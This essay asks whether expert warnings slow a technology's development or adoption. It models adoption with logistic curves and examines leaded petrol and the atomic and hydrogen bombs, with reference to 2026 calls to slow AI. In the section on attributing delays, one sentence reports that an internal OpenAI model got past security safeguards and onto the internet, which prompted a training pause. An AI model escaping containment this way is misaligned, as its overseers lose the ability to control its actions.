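# Do expert warnings slow the adoption of a technology? Six historical cases and what they say about AI

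## How to tell whether a warning slowed a technology

An expert warning is a public statement by someone with recognised technical knowledge that a technology may cause serious harm. Scientists and engineers have issued such warnings about leaded petrol, nuclear weapons, nuclear power, the splicing of genes between organisms (recombinant DNA), the ozone-destroying gases called CFCs and genetically modified crops, sometimes while developing the technology themselves. The old question of whether such warnings slow a technology became political in 2026, when departing researchers and then the heads of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies called for slower AI development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports the latest of these calls, on 30 November, and the presidential adviser David Sacks's retort that one of the plans is "regulatory capture",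 in which firms shape the rules that govern them. Both sides appeal to history. The newspaper columnist Dobie compares the executives with Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, who warned in 1955 that nuclear weapons could end humanity (*AI race needs human judgment and restraint*, 2026). The political scientist Mueller compares them with prophets whose catastrophes never arrived (*Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, 2026).

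One of Mueller's examples shows why a list of failed alarms settles little. After the poison gas of the First World War, the British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Armies almost never used chemical weapons in that next war. Mueller counts this as a failed alarm, but it could just as well be a success, if public fear made governments hold back. He partly concedes this by agreeing with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. Choosing between the two readings requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the warning, which can only be inferred.

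### Experts, motives, and what a warning is aimed at

It is hard to say who counts as an expert. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off the debate of September 2026, was a 27-year-old junior researcher. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes the press for assuming that the people who make a technology know best what it will do. The criticism has some merit, since making a refrigerant teaches a chemist almost nothing about the upper atmosphere. But makers often see failures before anyone else does, so for any warning we should ask what its author was in a position to know.

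A warning is sincere if its author believes it, and self-interested if it brings its author money, market position or influence. It can be both, and neither label settles whether it is true. *'I told you so' will be too late when it comes to AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) lists motives AI executives might have for supporting a slowdown. They might want relief from a hugely expensive race, a cosy cartel with captured regulators, a way to head off outside rules, or a show of their importance to national security. The column still backs the slowdown, partly because governments already regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear plants, and rightly. A false alarm is a warning about a danger that good evidence later shows to have been absent or negligible. The absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence that a warning was a false alarm, as the gas example suggests.

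Development is the research and engineering that make a technology possible or more capable. Adoption is the spread of its use among people, firms or states. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish three stages, invention (new methods), innovation (products built on them) and adoption, and argue that they happen on different timescales.

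A warning can slow a technology's development without slowing its adoption. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model (one at or near the highest existing level of capability) for research on more capable successors. Neither step restricts anyone's use of the models already on sale. A warning can also slow adoption while development continues. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue by a research group, includes the campaigns that persuaded European supermarkets to drop genetically modified food, which does not in itself stop laboratories from developing it.

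### Routes from a warning to a delay

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, says researchers can restrain themselves by abstaining from the work, talking colleagues out of it, or keeping the results quiet. A journal could, for instance, check a finding and record who made it first without publishing the details. By Grace's account, the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues arranged something close to this in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Self-restraint is vulnerable because each laboratory fears being left behind. Fountain (2026), in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research*, calls this a collective action problem and says the biologists who met at Asilomar, in California, solved one.

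Users can refuse a technology, as the supermarkets did on their customers' behalf. Regulators can ban a product, license it or impose a moratorium, which is a temporary halt. Such halts can also do harm. Grace cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

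Extra inspections, longer approvals and more expensive insurance raise costs even without a ban, which makes each new unit less attractive to buy or build. Sacks has this effect in mind, since large AI firms can absorb such fixed costs but small ones can't. If that is right, the same rule would slow some firms and protect others.

A warning can also backfire. A physicist who warns that a new bomb could destroy a city also tells every government that such a bomb may be possible. AI Impacts uses the phrase "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, for an event that makes a country realise a competitor has an ability it lacks. Rivals who hear a warning this way speed up their own work. President Trump responded to the AI warnings of September 2026 by calling them "a hoax" and pointing to the race with China, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*.

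### The adoption curve

To say that a warning "slowed" adoption, one needs some picture of how adoption normally goes. The economist Zvi Griliches, who studied how American farmers took up hybrid seed corn, found much the same pattern almost everywhere. Change is slow at first, Griliches (1960) wrote, fastest at about the midpoint, and slow again as use nears its final level. The logistic function gives that S shape:

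N(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here t is time in years, and N(t) is the amount of the technology in use at that time, such as cars on the road or acres planted. K is the ceiling that use approaches but never reaches, r is the growth rate per year, and t0 is the time when use reaches half of K. The notation exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The formula comes from population biology, where, as *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) explains, r is the growth rate of a population and K is the capacity of its environment to sustain it. While N is much smaller than K, growth is nearly exponential, and with r = 0.5 use rises by about 65% a year.

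A warning can alter the curve in three ways. A halt stops growth for a while before it resumes as before, so t0 moves later while r and K stay the same. A drag lowers r, so use grows more slowly. A ceiling lowers K, so use levels off at a lower level than it otherwise would have.

A technology with r = 0.5 a year and t0 = 10 years has use equal to 1/(1 + e⁵) of K in year 0, or about 0.67%. Its use reaches 90% of K at t = t0 + (ln 9)/r, which is 10 + 2.197/0.5, or about 14.4 years.

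| Effect of the warning | r | t0 | When use reaches 90% of the original K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 10 | 14.4 years |
| One-year halt | 0.5 | 11 | 15.4 years |
| Drag from year 0 | 0.4 | 12.5 | 18.0 years |
| Ceiling cut to half of K | 0.5 | 10 | Never |

In the drag row, t0 becomes 12.5 because the technology still starts from 0.67%, which requires r × t0 to equal 5 as before. The drag cuts the growth rate by only a fifth, yet it delays 90% use by 3.6 years. A one-year moratorium would be bigger news but would delay it by only one year. The delay is shorter if the drag begins later. If r falls to 0.4 only at the midpoint, in year 10, use reaches 90% at 15.5 years, a delay of 1.1 years.

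If K falls below the amount already in use, the model gives a decline toward the new ceiling. Phase-outs look like this.

Real data seldom separate these effects clearly. In the logistic model the growth rate is r(1 − N/K). Suppose r is 0.5 a year and use is at 5% of K, so the growth rate is 0.475 a year. If a warning then halves K, the rate falls to 0.45, a difference that ordinary noise in sales figures would hide. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) makes the more general point that, with two competing technologies, estimating the timescale of diffusion requires data from beyond the midpoint. Analysts sometimes avoid this problem by assuming a value for the ceiling. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023), for example, sets it at the size of the car fleet. That is reasonable for a forecast, but it rules out the possibility that a warning lowered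 the ceiling.

*Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) uses a better measure for this purpose, the speed at which a technology moves between fixed shares of the market (0 to 10%, 10 to 30%, 30 to 50%), which needs no fitted curve. In the example above, use takes 2.7 years to climb from 10% to 30% and 1.7 years to climb from 30% to 50%. The drag lengthens both periods by a quarter, while a one-year halt adds a year only to the period it falls in.

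None of this works for development, which has no obvious K. The evidence there consists mostly of when a laboratory stopped, when it restarted, and how soon a rival got the same result.

### Attributing a delay

The easiest check is timing, since a cause has to come before its effect. AI Impacts notes that utilities had already cancelled many planned reactors, and safety rules were already tightening, before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. No new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades after the accident, but the accident may have deepened a slump that had already begun.

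Timing can also mislead, because a slowdown that coincides with warnings may have another cause. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026. Business Standard reports that the pause followed an incident in which an internal model got past security safeguards and onto the internet. Warnings were loudest that same month, so a historian fifty years from now might well link the pause to them.

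Comparing places helps because a place without the warning can stand in for the counterfactual. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a separate logistic curve to each state and crop district and summarized the differences between them by origin, slope and ceiling (in effect t0, r and K). Some districts started late, with no warning involved, because breeders had been slow to develop hybrids that suited them and seed producers had been slow to move in. If a health scare had circulated only in those districts, a careless analyst would have blamed it for the entire lag.

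Countries differ in more ways than corn districts do. Opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease, which spread from cattle to people, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep among the events behind the rise, though neither had much to do with crops.

Technologies also stall for reasons unrelated to warnings. Alexander Fleming noticed what a mould did to bacteria in 1928, but, as Grace points out, nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. No warning caused that eleven-year delay. War can stop production completely, as it did when American factories made no civilian cars between 1942 and 1945. There can be rival explanations even where restraint seems to have worked. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing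 AI* argues that most American allies stopped short of nuclear weapons because they expected the United States to defend them, and that the non-proliferation treaty deserves much less credit. Whether or not this is right, anyone who credits a warning has to answer claims like it.

### Warning shots and the Collingridge dilemma

Accidents need to be considered separately because they often follow expert warnings. A warning shot is an accident or near miss that makes a danger visible before the worst has happened. (AI Impacts also quotes a stricter definition that counts only global catastrophes, which would exclude Three Mile Island, whose harm was too small to measure.) When an accident changes policy after years of expert warnings, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The accident might have been enough on its own, or people might have understood it only because experts had already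 explained the danger.

Much of this stems from a problem that Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people could still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes the later difficulty to people and institutions adjusting their behaviour to the technology, and to the growth of groups with an interest in keeping it. The worked example has a similar problem, since a drag has the most effect when it starts early, but the data that would reveal it arrive after the midpoint.

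The dilemma does not always hold, and *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* contains an argument that it is not a dilemma at all. An expert who warns early and correctly has overcome the early lack of knowledge. A good substitute, meaning another product that does the same job without the alleged danger, can make it easier to change course late. Collingridge himself recommended choosing decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out badly, rather than relying on better prediction.

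So there are five things to find out about any historical case:

1. Who warned, and what did they stand to gain or lose by it?
2. Was the warning right, on the evidence available now?
3. What changed afterwards, in development or in adoption, and did the change look like a halt, a drag or a ceiling?
4. What else could explain the change, including cost, accidents, war, or a slowdown already under way?
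5. How long did it last? A pause of some months and a ban that outlives everyone who asked for it are very different results, even if the same sort of letter set them off.

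## Leaded petrol: warnings in the 1920s and a phase-out fifty years later

Tetraethyl lead is a compound that stops petrol engines from "knocking". Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors (GM), explained the problem at a federal meeting recorded in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). In a car engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of petrol and air, and a spark then lights it. Squeezing the mixture harder gets more work out of the same fuel, but it could also make ordinary petrol burn sixty or seventy times faster than it should. This knocking could damage the engine, and drivers took the noise for a fault. Adding about three cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol prevented it.

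In December 1921, GM researchers led by Thomas Midgley found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engine knock. According to Kovarik's *Ethyl* (2005), a penny's worth treated a gallon. Midgley estimated in 1923 that GM could take a fifth of the petrol market at three cents a gallon, which would bring in about $36 million a year. In 1924 GM and its part-owner, the chemical company DuPont, joined Standard Oil of New Jersey in setting up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive under a brand name that left out the word "lead".

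Mixing 10 to 20% ethanol into petrol also prevented engine knock, and other industrial countries used such blends routinely. In April 1925 Midgley falsely told chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material known to science that would do the job, though he had privately called alcohol "the fuel of the future" in 1922. Ethanol would not necessarily have been an easy substitute. Speakers in 1925 expected Americans to burn 15 billion gallons of petrol a year, so even a 10% blend would have needed 1.5 billion gallons of alcohol. Kovarik shows that alternatives existed, but not that distillers could have supplied that much. However, oil companies were also selling benzene blends, and better refining was starting to raise the quality of petrol without any additive.

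### Warnings from 1922

The first official warning about leaded petrol came in October 1922, before sales began on 1 February 1923. William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the Public Health Service, wrote to the Assistant Surgeon General that it might be "a serious menace to the public health" because lead dust would hang low over busy streets. According to *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985), the Assistant Surgeon General wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would reveal any risk. He proposed relying on industry for data instead. When the Surgeon General asked DuPont about safety that December, Midgley replied that nobody had any experimental data, but that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

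GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to do the testing. The contract at first let the Bureau report its conclusions fairly freely, but by August 1924 it gave the Ethyl Corporation the right to approve papers before publication.

The two best-known critics were Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had worked on war gases, and Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning. Neither had a rival product to sell, and Henderson had turned down a research contract from GM because it gave him too little freedom. Some critics had a financial stake, such as the owner of a competing car company who accused the Bureau of working for GM. But the financial interest was mostly on the side that denied the danger, whereas AI companies are now accused of having a financial interest in warning about AI. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*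 quotes an April 1925 speech in which Henderson predicted that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government woke up to the danger.

### Bayway and the halt

For almost two years the warnings had no visible effect on sales. Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 workers in the tetraethyl lead section of Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey died, and 35 more developed tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Newspapers called the product "looney gas". New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned it, and New York City's ban lasted more than three years. Midgley, who had taken a long holiday about a year earlier to recover from lead poisoning, washed his hands in the fluid in front of reporters.

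The Bureau of Mines published its findings the day after the fifth death and called the danger to the public in the streets "seemingly remote". Hamilton objected that the Bureau had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages where lead dust could not build up.

The Ethyl Corporation voluntarily stopped general sales on 5 May 1925, two weeks before the Surgeon General's conference on 20 May. (Rosner and Markowitz put the suspension at the end of the conference, but a delegate pointed out during it that the product was already off the market.) The Surgeon General told the delegates that no federal law gave the Public Health Service power over such a substance.

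At the conference, Henderson estimated how much lead people would inhale from street air. He and a colleague had measured carbon monoxide in New York streets at about one part in 10,000. If every car burned leaded petrol and all the lead left the exhaust, each litre of carbon monoxide would come with roughly 1.3 milligrams of lead. Someone breathing 4,000 to 5,000 litres of street air over ten hours would then take in about half a milligram. A toxicologist whom Henderson cited thought one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Corporation, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and said only proven facts should stop it.

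The delegates asked for a committee of seven experts to report by January, with public money alone paying for the work.

### The study that reopened the market

The committee's investigators examined 252 men in Ohio, where some firms had used leaded petrol since 1923. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) gives the design and the results.

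| Group | Men | Exposure | Lead in faeces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Drivers, petrol without lead | Small amounts |
| B | 77 | Drivers, leaded petrol | Practically the same as A |
| C | 21 | Garage and filling-station workers, petrol without lead | Slightly more than the drivers |
| D | 57 | Garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | More than C; 15% of men at or above 0.3 mg per gram of ash |
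| E | 61 | Factory workers exposed to lead dust | Over 80% of men above 0.3 mg per gram of ash |

One doctor took each man's work history and gave him a random number, so the other examiners and the laboratory staff did not know who had handled leaded petrol. They also counted "stippled" red blood cells, a sign of lead absorption, and tested forearm strength. Stippling followed much the same pattern as the lead in the faeces. Nobody in groups B or D had clear symptoms of lead poisoning after about two years of exposure. The committee concluded in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled its use.

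The study was careful for its time, and its blinding was particularly good. The committee also acknowledged its main weaknesses. It had studied few men for a short time, lead poisoning can take much longer than two years to appear, and widespread use of leaded petrol might create conditions "very different from those studied". The committee asked Congress to pay for continued research. Kovarik's *Ten myths about leaded gasoline* reports that many members privately thought the study "half baked".

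The study also included only adult men. Groups A and B both drove in Dayton, in the region where leaded petrol first came into general use, so comparing them could show the effect of the fuel in a man's own car but not of the lead he breathed from other cars, which was the exposure that worried Clark and Henderson.

Reid Hunt, a committee member, estimated street exposure at 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. He relied on an Ethyl Corporation test that implied most of the lead stayed in the engine. A 1961 survey of three cities found 1.4 to 25 micrograms, at least 70 times more. Henderson's error was much smaller. His figure works out at over 100 micrograms, at least four times the measured levels, though he had assumed heavy New York traffic and no lead stuck in the silencer.

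### Adoption after 1926

By September 1926, filling stations had signs announcing that Ethyl was back, which Sparks (1926) mocked in *Ethyl Gas*, published in the communist *Daily Worker*. The break in general sales had lasted about a year. In the 27 months before it, the company sold some 300 million gallons of leaded petrol, probably 1 or 2% of all American petrol. Kovarik puts the share at 90% from 1930 to 1976. The 1930 date is a round one, but even if the share didn't reach 90% until the mid-1930s, this was very fast growth. On the logistic curve, the break looks like a halt that left later growth and the eventual ceiling more or less unchanged.

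It probably took a disaster as public as Bayway to stop sales, since two years of warnings had achieved nothing. By Kovarik's count, seven workers had also died at GM's and DuPont's plants in the year or so before Bayway, but nobody outside the companies saw what connected the deaths. A factory accident would normally lead to new factory rules, but Henderson, Hamilton and others turned this one into a debate about the safety of leaded petrol on the streets.

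The accident also drew attention to the wrong danger. The men at Bayway had handled the concentrated compound, and the companies could address that risk by enclosing the process and no longer sending concentrated fluid to filling stations. After they did, a slower harm remained, but it caused no deaths that newspapers could report.

### The Kehoe rule

Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician and the Ethyl Corporation's medical director, told the 1925 conference that the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed an actual hazard. Until then, he said, nobody should throw away such a useful material "on the basis of opinions". The principle that a product stays on the market until someone proves that it does harm became known as the Kehoe rule.

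Joseph Aub of Harvard wanted the opposite. He calculated that treating all American petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of lead over the country every year, and said the companies should first prove this was not poisonous. (At the peak in 1973 the figure was about 200,000 tons.)

There is a serious argument for Kehoe's position. Nobody can prove that a substance is harmless in every circumstance, and a rule requiring such proof would have banned petrol itself. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, wrote in a private letter that the case against lead applied to "the thousand and one other poisons" of modern life. Hayhurst was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which he did not mention to the labour group he was advising, but the argument doesn't depend on his honesty. However, the demand for proof should grow with the number of people exposed and with how hard the exposure is to reverse,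 and both were reasons to demand more proof for lead.

The Kehoe rule also works only if somebody independent looks for proof of harm. Congress never funded the research that the committee had asked for. Kehoe wrote that industry should carry on the work at its own expense, and he carried it on for about four decades, with a laboratory named after Kettering. Kovarik sums up Kehoe's position in four claims: absorbing lead is natural, the body can cope with it, it does no harm below a threshold, and the public was far below that threshold. Kehoe ran experiments in which volunteers ate or breathed lead for months or years, and used the results to set the threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. Doctors used these figures for decades. Hardly anyone outside the industry was paying for research that might produce contrary evidence, so companies did not have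 to hide a body of it.

Kehoe's first claim was already doubtful in 1925. His untreated guinea pigs contained as much lead as the treated ones, because he had housed both near old cans of the additive. Kehoe called this an experimental mistake, but Henderson thought it showed how easily lead spreads. Kehoe then found lead in men from a city where nobody sold leaded petrol, and took this to mean that lead in the body was normal. Aub replied that most people tested with good methods had none in their excreta.

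Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, settled the point forty years later while trying to date the Earth from the decay of uranium into lead. Lead from the air, his clothes and his hair kept contaminating the samples, so he developed strict ways to keep it out. His clean measurements showed that earlier scientists had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level. His 1965 paper put the lead in the northern atmosphere at about 1,000 times the natural amount. Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Both men testified to the Senate in 1966. Patterson lost research funding over his stand, but later work on Arctic ice and ocean sediments supported his findings. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives an estimated pre-industrial blood level of 0.016 micrograms per decilitre. In the late 1970s,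 nearly 80% of young American children had levels above 10.

This showed that the normal lead level was not natural, but did not show that it was harmful. The main evidence of harm came from researchers such as Herbert Needleman, whose group measured lead in the teeth of 2,500 schoolchildren from 1974. After adjusting for social class and other differences, the group found that children with more lead did worse on every measure of school performance.

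### Two causes of the phase-out

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut three exhaust pollutants by 90%, and lead was not one of them. GM preferred to do this with the catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust gas on a platinum surface that lead ruins, so most new cars from 1975 needed unleaded petrol. GM no longer had a stake in lead, because it had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962.

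Separately, in February 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed cutting lead in petrol on health grounds. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* describes how hard it was to find scientists who would publicly support the proposal. In 1973 the agency announced limits due to take effect in 1975. The Ethyl Corporation sued, and a panel of judges threw the rules out in 1974. In 1976 the full court restored them and ended the Kehoe rule for leaded petrol in American law, holding that the agency could act as a precaution without proof of actual harm.

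Converters alone would eventually have ended leaded petrol, as older cars were scrapped. Health rules cut the lead in the fuel those cars were still burning. In 1985, ten years after converters arrived, 40% of petrol sold was still leaded. That year the EPA lowered the limit on lead from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5, and in January 1986 to 0.1. Cars without converters had no mechanical need for less lead, so the cuts were due to the health evidence. The order of events also suggests that converters made the health rules easier to pass, since by 1985 filling stations everywhere sold unleaded petrol and the car industry no longer had a reason to oppose them.

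The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1 January 1996, when it already made up less than 1% of sales. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. Governments acted much sooner on CFCs, which were also industrial chemicals whose harm was slow and invisible.

### How much harm

McFarland and colleagues (2022) combined national blood surveys with records of leaded petrol use to estimate the childhood blood lead of Americans alive in 2015, including those born before the surveys began. They then used a published relationship between blood lead and IQ to estimate the IQ points lost. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* reports their estimates of about 824 million IQ points lost and more than 170 million people with childhood levels above the threshold of clinical concern. The accuracy of the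 total depends on the reconstruction for older people and the assumed link to IQ. Lead also came from paint and pipes, which a method based on petrol records can't fully separate. But blood lead fell steeply as petrol lead did, in the United States and in many other countries, so petrol was clearly a large part of the exposure.

The 1920s warnings were right, though not in every detail. Henderson expected lead poisoning that a trained doctor could diagnose, but McFarland and colleagues estimate an average loss of about 2.6 IQ points per person, which is too small for a doctor to notice in a single child.

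## The atomic and hydrogen bombs: warnings from the scientists who built them

Everyone who understood the atomic bomb accepted that it would hurt people, whereas scientists argued for decades over whether leaded petrol did. The scientists who warned about the bomb disagreed over whether anyone could build one, how soon a rival would, and whether restraint by one side would lead the other to hold back.

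### Two warnings in 1939

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process physicists soon called fission. If each fission released new neutrons, these could split more nuclei in a chain reaction. If every fission causes two more, then after eighty doublings the chain splits about half a kilogram of uranium, which releases as much energy as roughly 8,000 tons of TNT.

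Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. He patented the idea in 1934, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with trusted laboratories. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable and suspected Szilard of wanting money from the patent. They were right that the reactions he had in mind would not work, since he did not yet know of fission, but they seem to have been wrong about his motive.

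In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a fission group in Paris, that physicists might need to stop publishing. He promised to cable if they agreed to stop. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist in New York, wrote to Paris without mentioning secrecy. His first answer to Szilard's proposal had been "Nuts!" No cable came for weeks, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing. They agreed to hold back their papers just after German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia.

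Szilard's friends then cabled Paris with a specific plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing, and laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Physicists in Britain, Denmark and Washington agreed to cooperate, but the French refused. They believed in open science, and they expected a bomb to be many years away because it would need tons of natural uranium. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and funding for work on nuclear power.

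On 22 April 1939 Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). George Thomson, a British physicist, decided to warn his government and start experiments. In Germany three scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Official research programmes followed in both countries, and the paper may have prompted Soviet scientists too. This is the best evidence that a warning can start a race, because these scientists told their governments that a bomb might be possible. But the published measurement prompted their warnings, and Leo Szilard had earlier warned against publishing it.

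The other warning of 1939 came with a call for more research. Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and had Albert Einstein sign it because Roosevelt knew of Einstein, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*. The letter, dated 2 August, warned that Germany might be working on a bomb and urged an American effort. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual view that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

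In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian says he thinks the letter mattered much less. Roosevelt only set up a small committee to pay for experiments, and by 1941 the Americans thought a bomb would probably be too difficult to build. That year a British committee concluded that the United States could build one. Its chairman was Thomson, whom the French paper had alarmed in 1939. The chairman of the American committee did not pass the British report on, so a visitor from Britain told its conclusions directly to Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, and Bush pushed the project into production by late 1942. Wellerstein doubts that the timetable would have changed much without Einstein. If he is right, the British report is a better example of a warning that started a race.

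Szilard's secrecy campaign had more success after war broke out. In 1940 he withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, now called plutonium. Fermi reluctantly withheld his measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so suits a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they could never get enough of. By the summer of 1940 a committee of physicists was screening American fission papers before publication, without a government order.

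MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, summarises Grace's study of the episode in *New report* (2015). Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The warning may therefore have delayed development, but only in Germany, the country Szilard feared.

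### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) finds that virtually no scientist challenged the bomb's development before Germany surrendered in May 1945. The warnings that followed concerned the bomb's use.

On 11 June a committee at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, finished its *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), which historians call the Franck Report. The committee wrote that the United States could not keep nuclear bombs to itself for more than a few years and that an arms race was certain without international control. It wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before any attack on Japan. Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes the committee's view that if a race was inevitable, the United States should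 delay its start as long as possible to increase its lead, so the case for a demonstration did not depend on mercy for the Japanese.

Franck took the report to Washington the next day. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide told him, untruthfully, that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was away, so he left it with an assistant. The Science Panel, a group of four senior physicists who advised Stimson's committee, did consider a demonstration. Its members included Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The panel replied that it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems.

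Szilard then organised a petition to President Truman, dated 17 July, which he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed. It asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition went through army channels and reached Stimson's office only on 1 August, five days before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima. Truman apparently never saw it.

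Delivering the warning better would probably not have changed the decision. Stimson's advisers had considered and rejected the main alternative, and they could cite scientists at least as eminent as Franck who agreed with them.

The Franck Report's forecast was good. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, while Los Alamos had assumed it would take until 1952. It is much less clear that a demonstration would have prevented an arms race, because the Soviet programme already existed.

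### The Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima the same warning became official policy for about a year. The State Department asked a group of consultants, including Oppenheimer, for a plan (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). The consultants thought inspectors could never catch every secret bomb project as long as nations ran their own mines and plants. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 therefore proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run all dangerous work. It would spread its plants among several countries so that none would have a great advantage if the system broke down.

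Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present a plan. Baruch, a financier who refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposals, made several changes to it. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | UN authority owns them | Private firms run them, under UN supervision | No international ownership |
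| American bombs | US hands them over in the last stage | US gives up little in the early stages | All states destroy their bombs within three months |
| Violations | Balance of plants among countries limits the damage | Swift punishment, with no Security Council veto | Each state punishes its own citizens, and the veto stays |

Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as the first step. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its uranium reserves and the secrecy of its research. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue. *Pravda* asked why the United States could keep making bombs for most of the process.

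The Soviet government had other reasons to refuse. Inspectors could have located its plants for an American attack, and it expected the United States and its allies to dominate any UN authority. Stalin also wanted his own bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

In December 1946 the UN commission voted ten to none for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Neither superpower had slowed its weapons work during the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by the middle of that year both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. They think the plan would have failed even with better diplomacy, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would have exposed the other to attack. I find that argument persuasive for 1946, though it depends on what inspectors need to see.

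### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of 1949 led several American physicists, notably Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, to press for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". A fission bomb would ignite deuterium, which was cheap, and adding more of it would make a bigger explosion, so the weapon had no natural size limit. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to go ahead.

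Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met at the end of October 1949, and none supported an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. The committee gave the project a better than even chance of success within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). It objected that only a full test could show whether a design worked, that the Super might do no more damage per dollar than atomic bombs, and that a weapon able to devastate hundreds of square miles could not spare civilians. The members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and they recommended more work on small atomic bombs for the battlefield.

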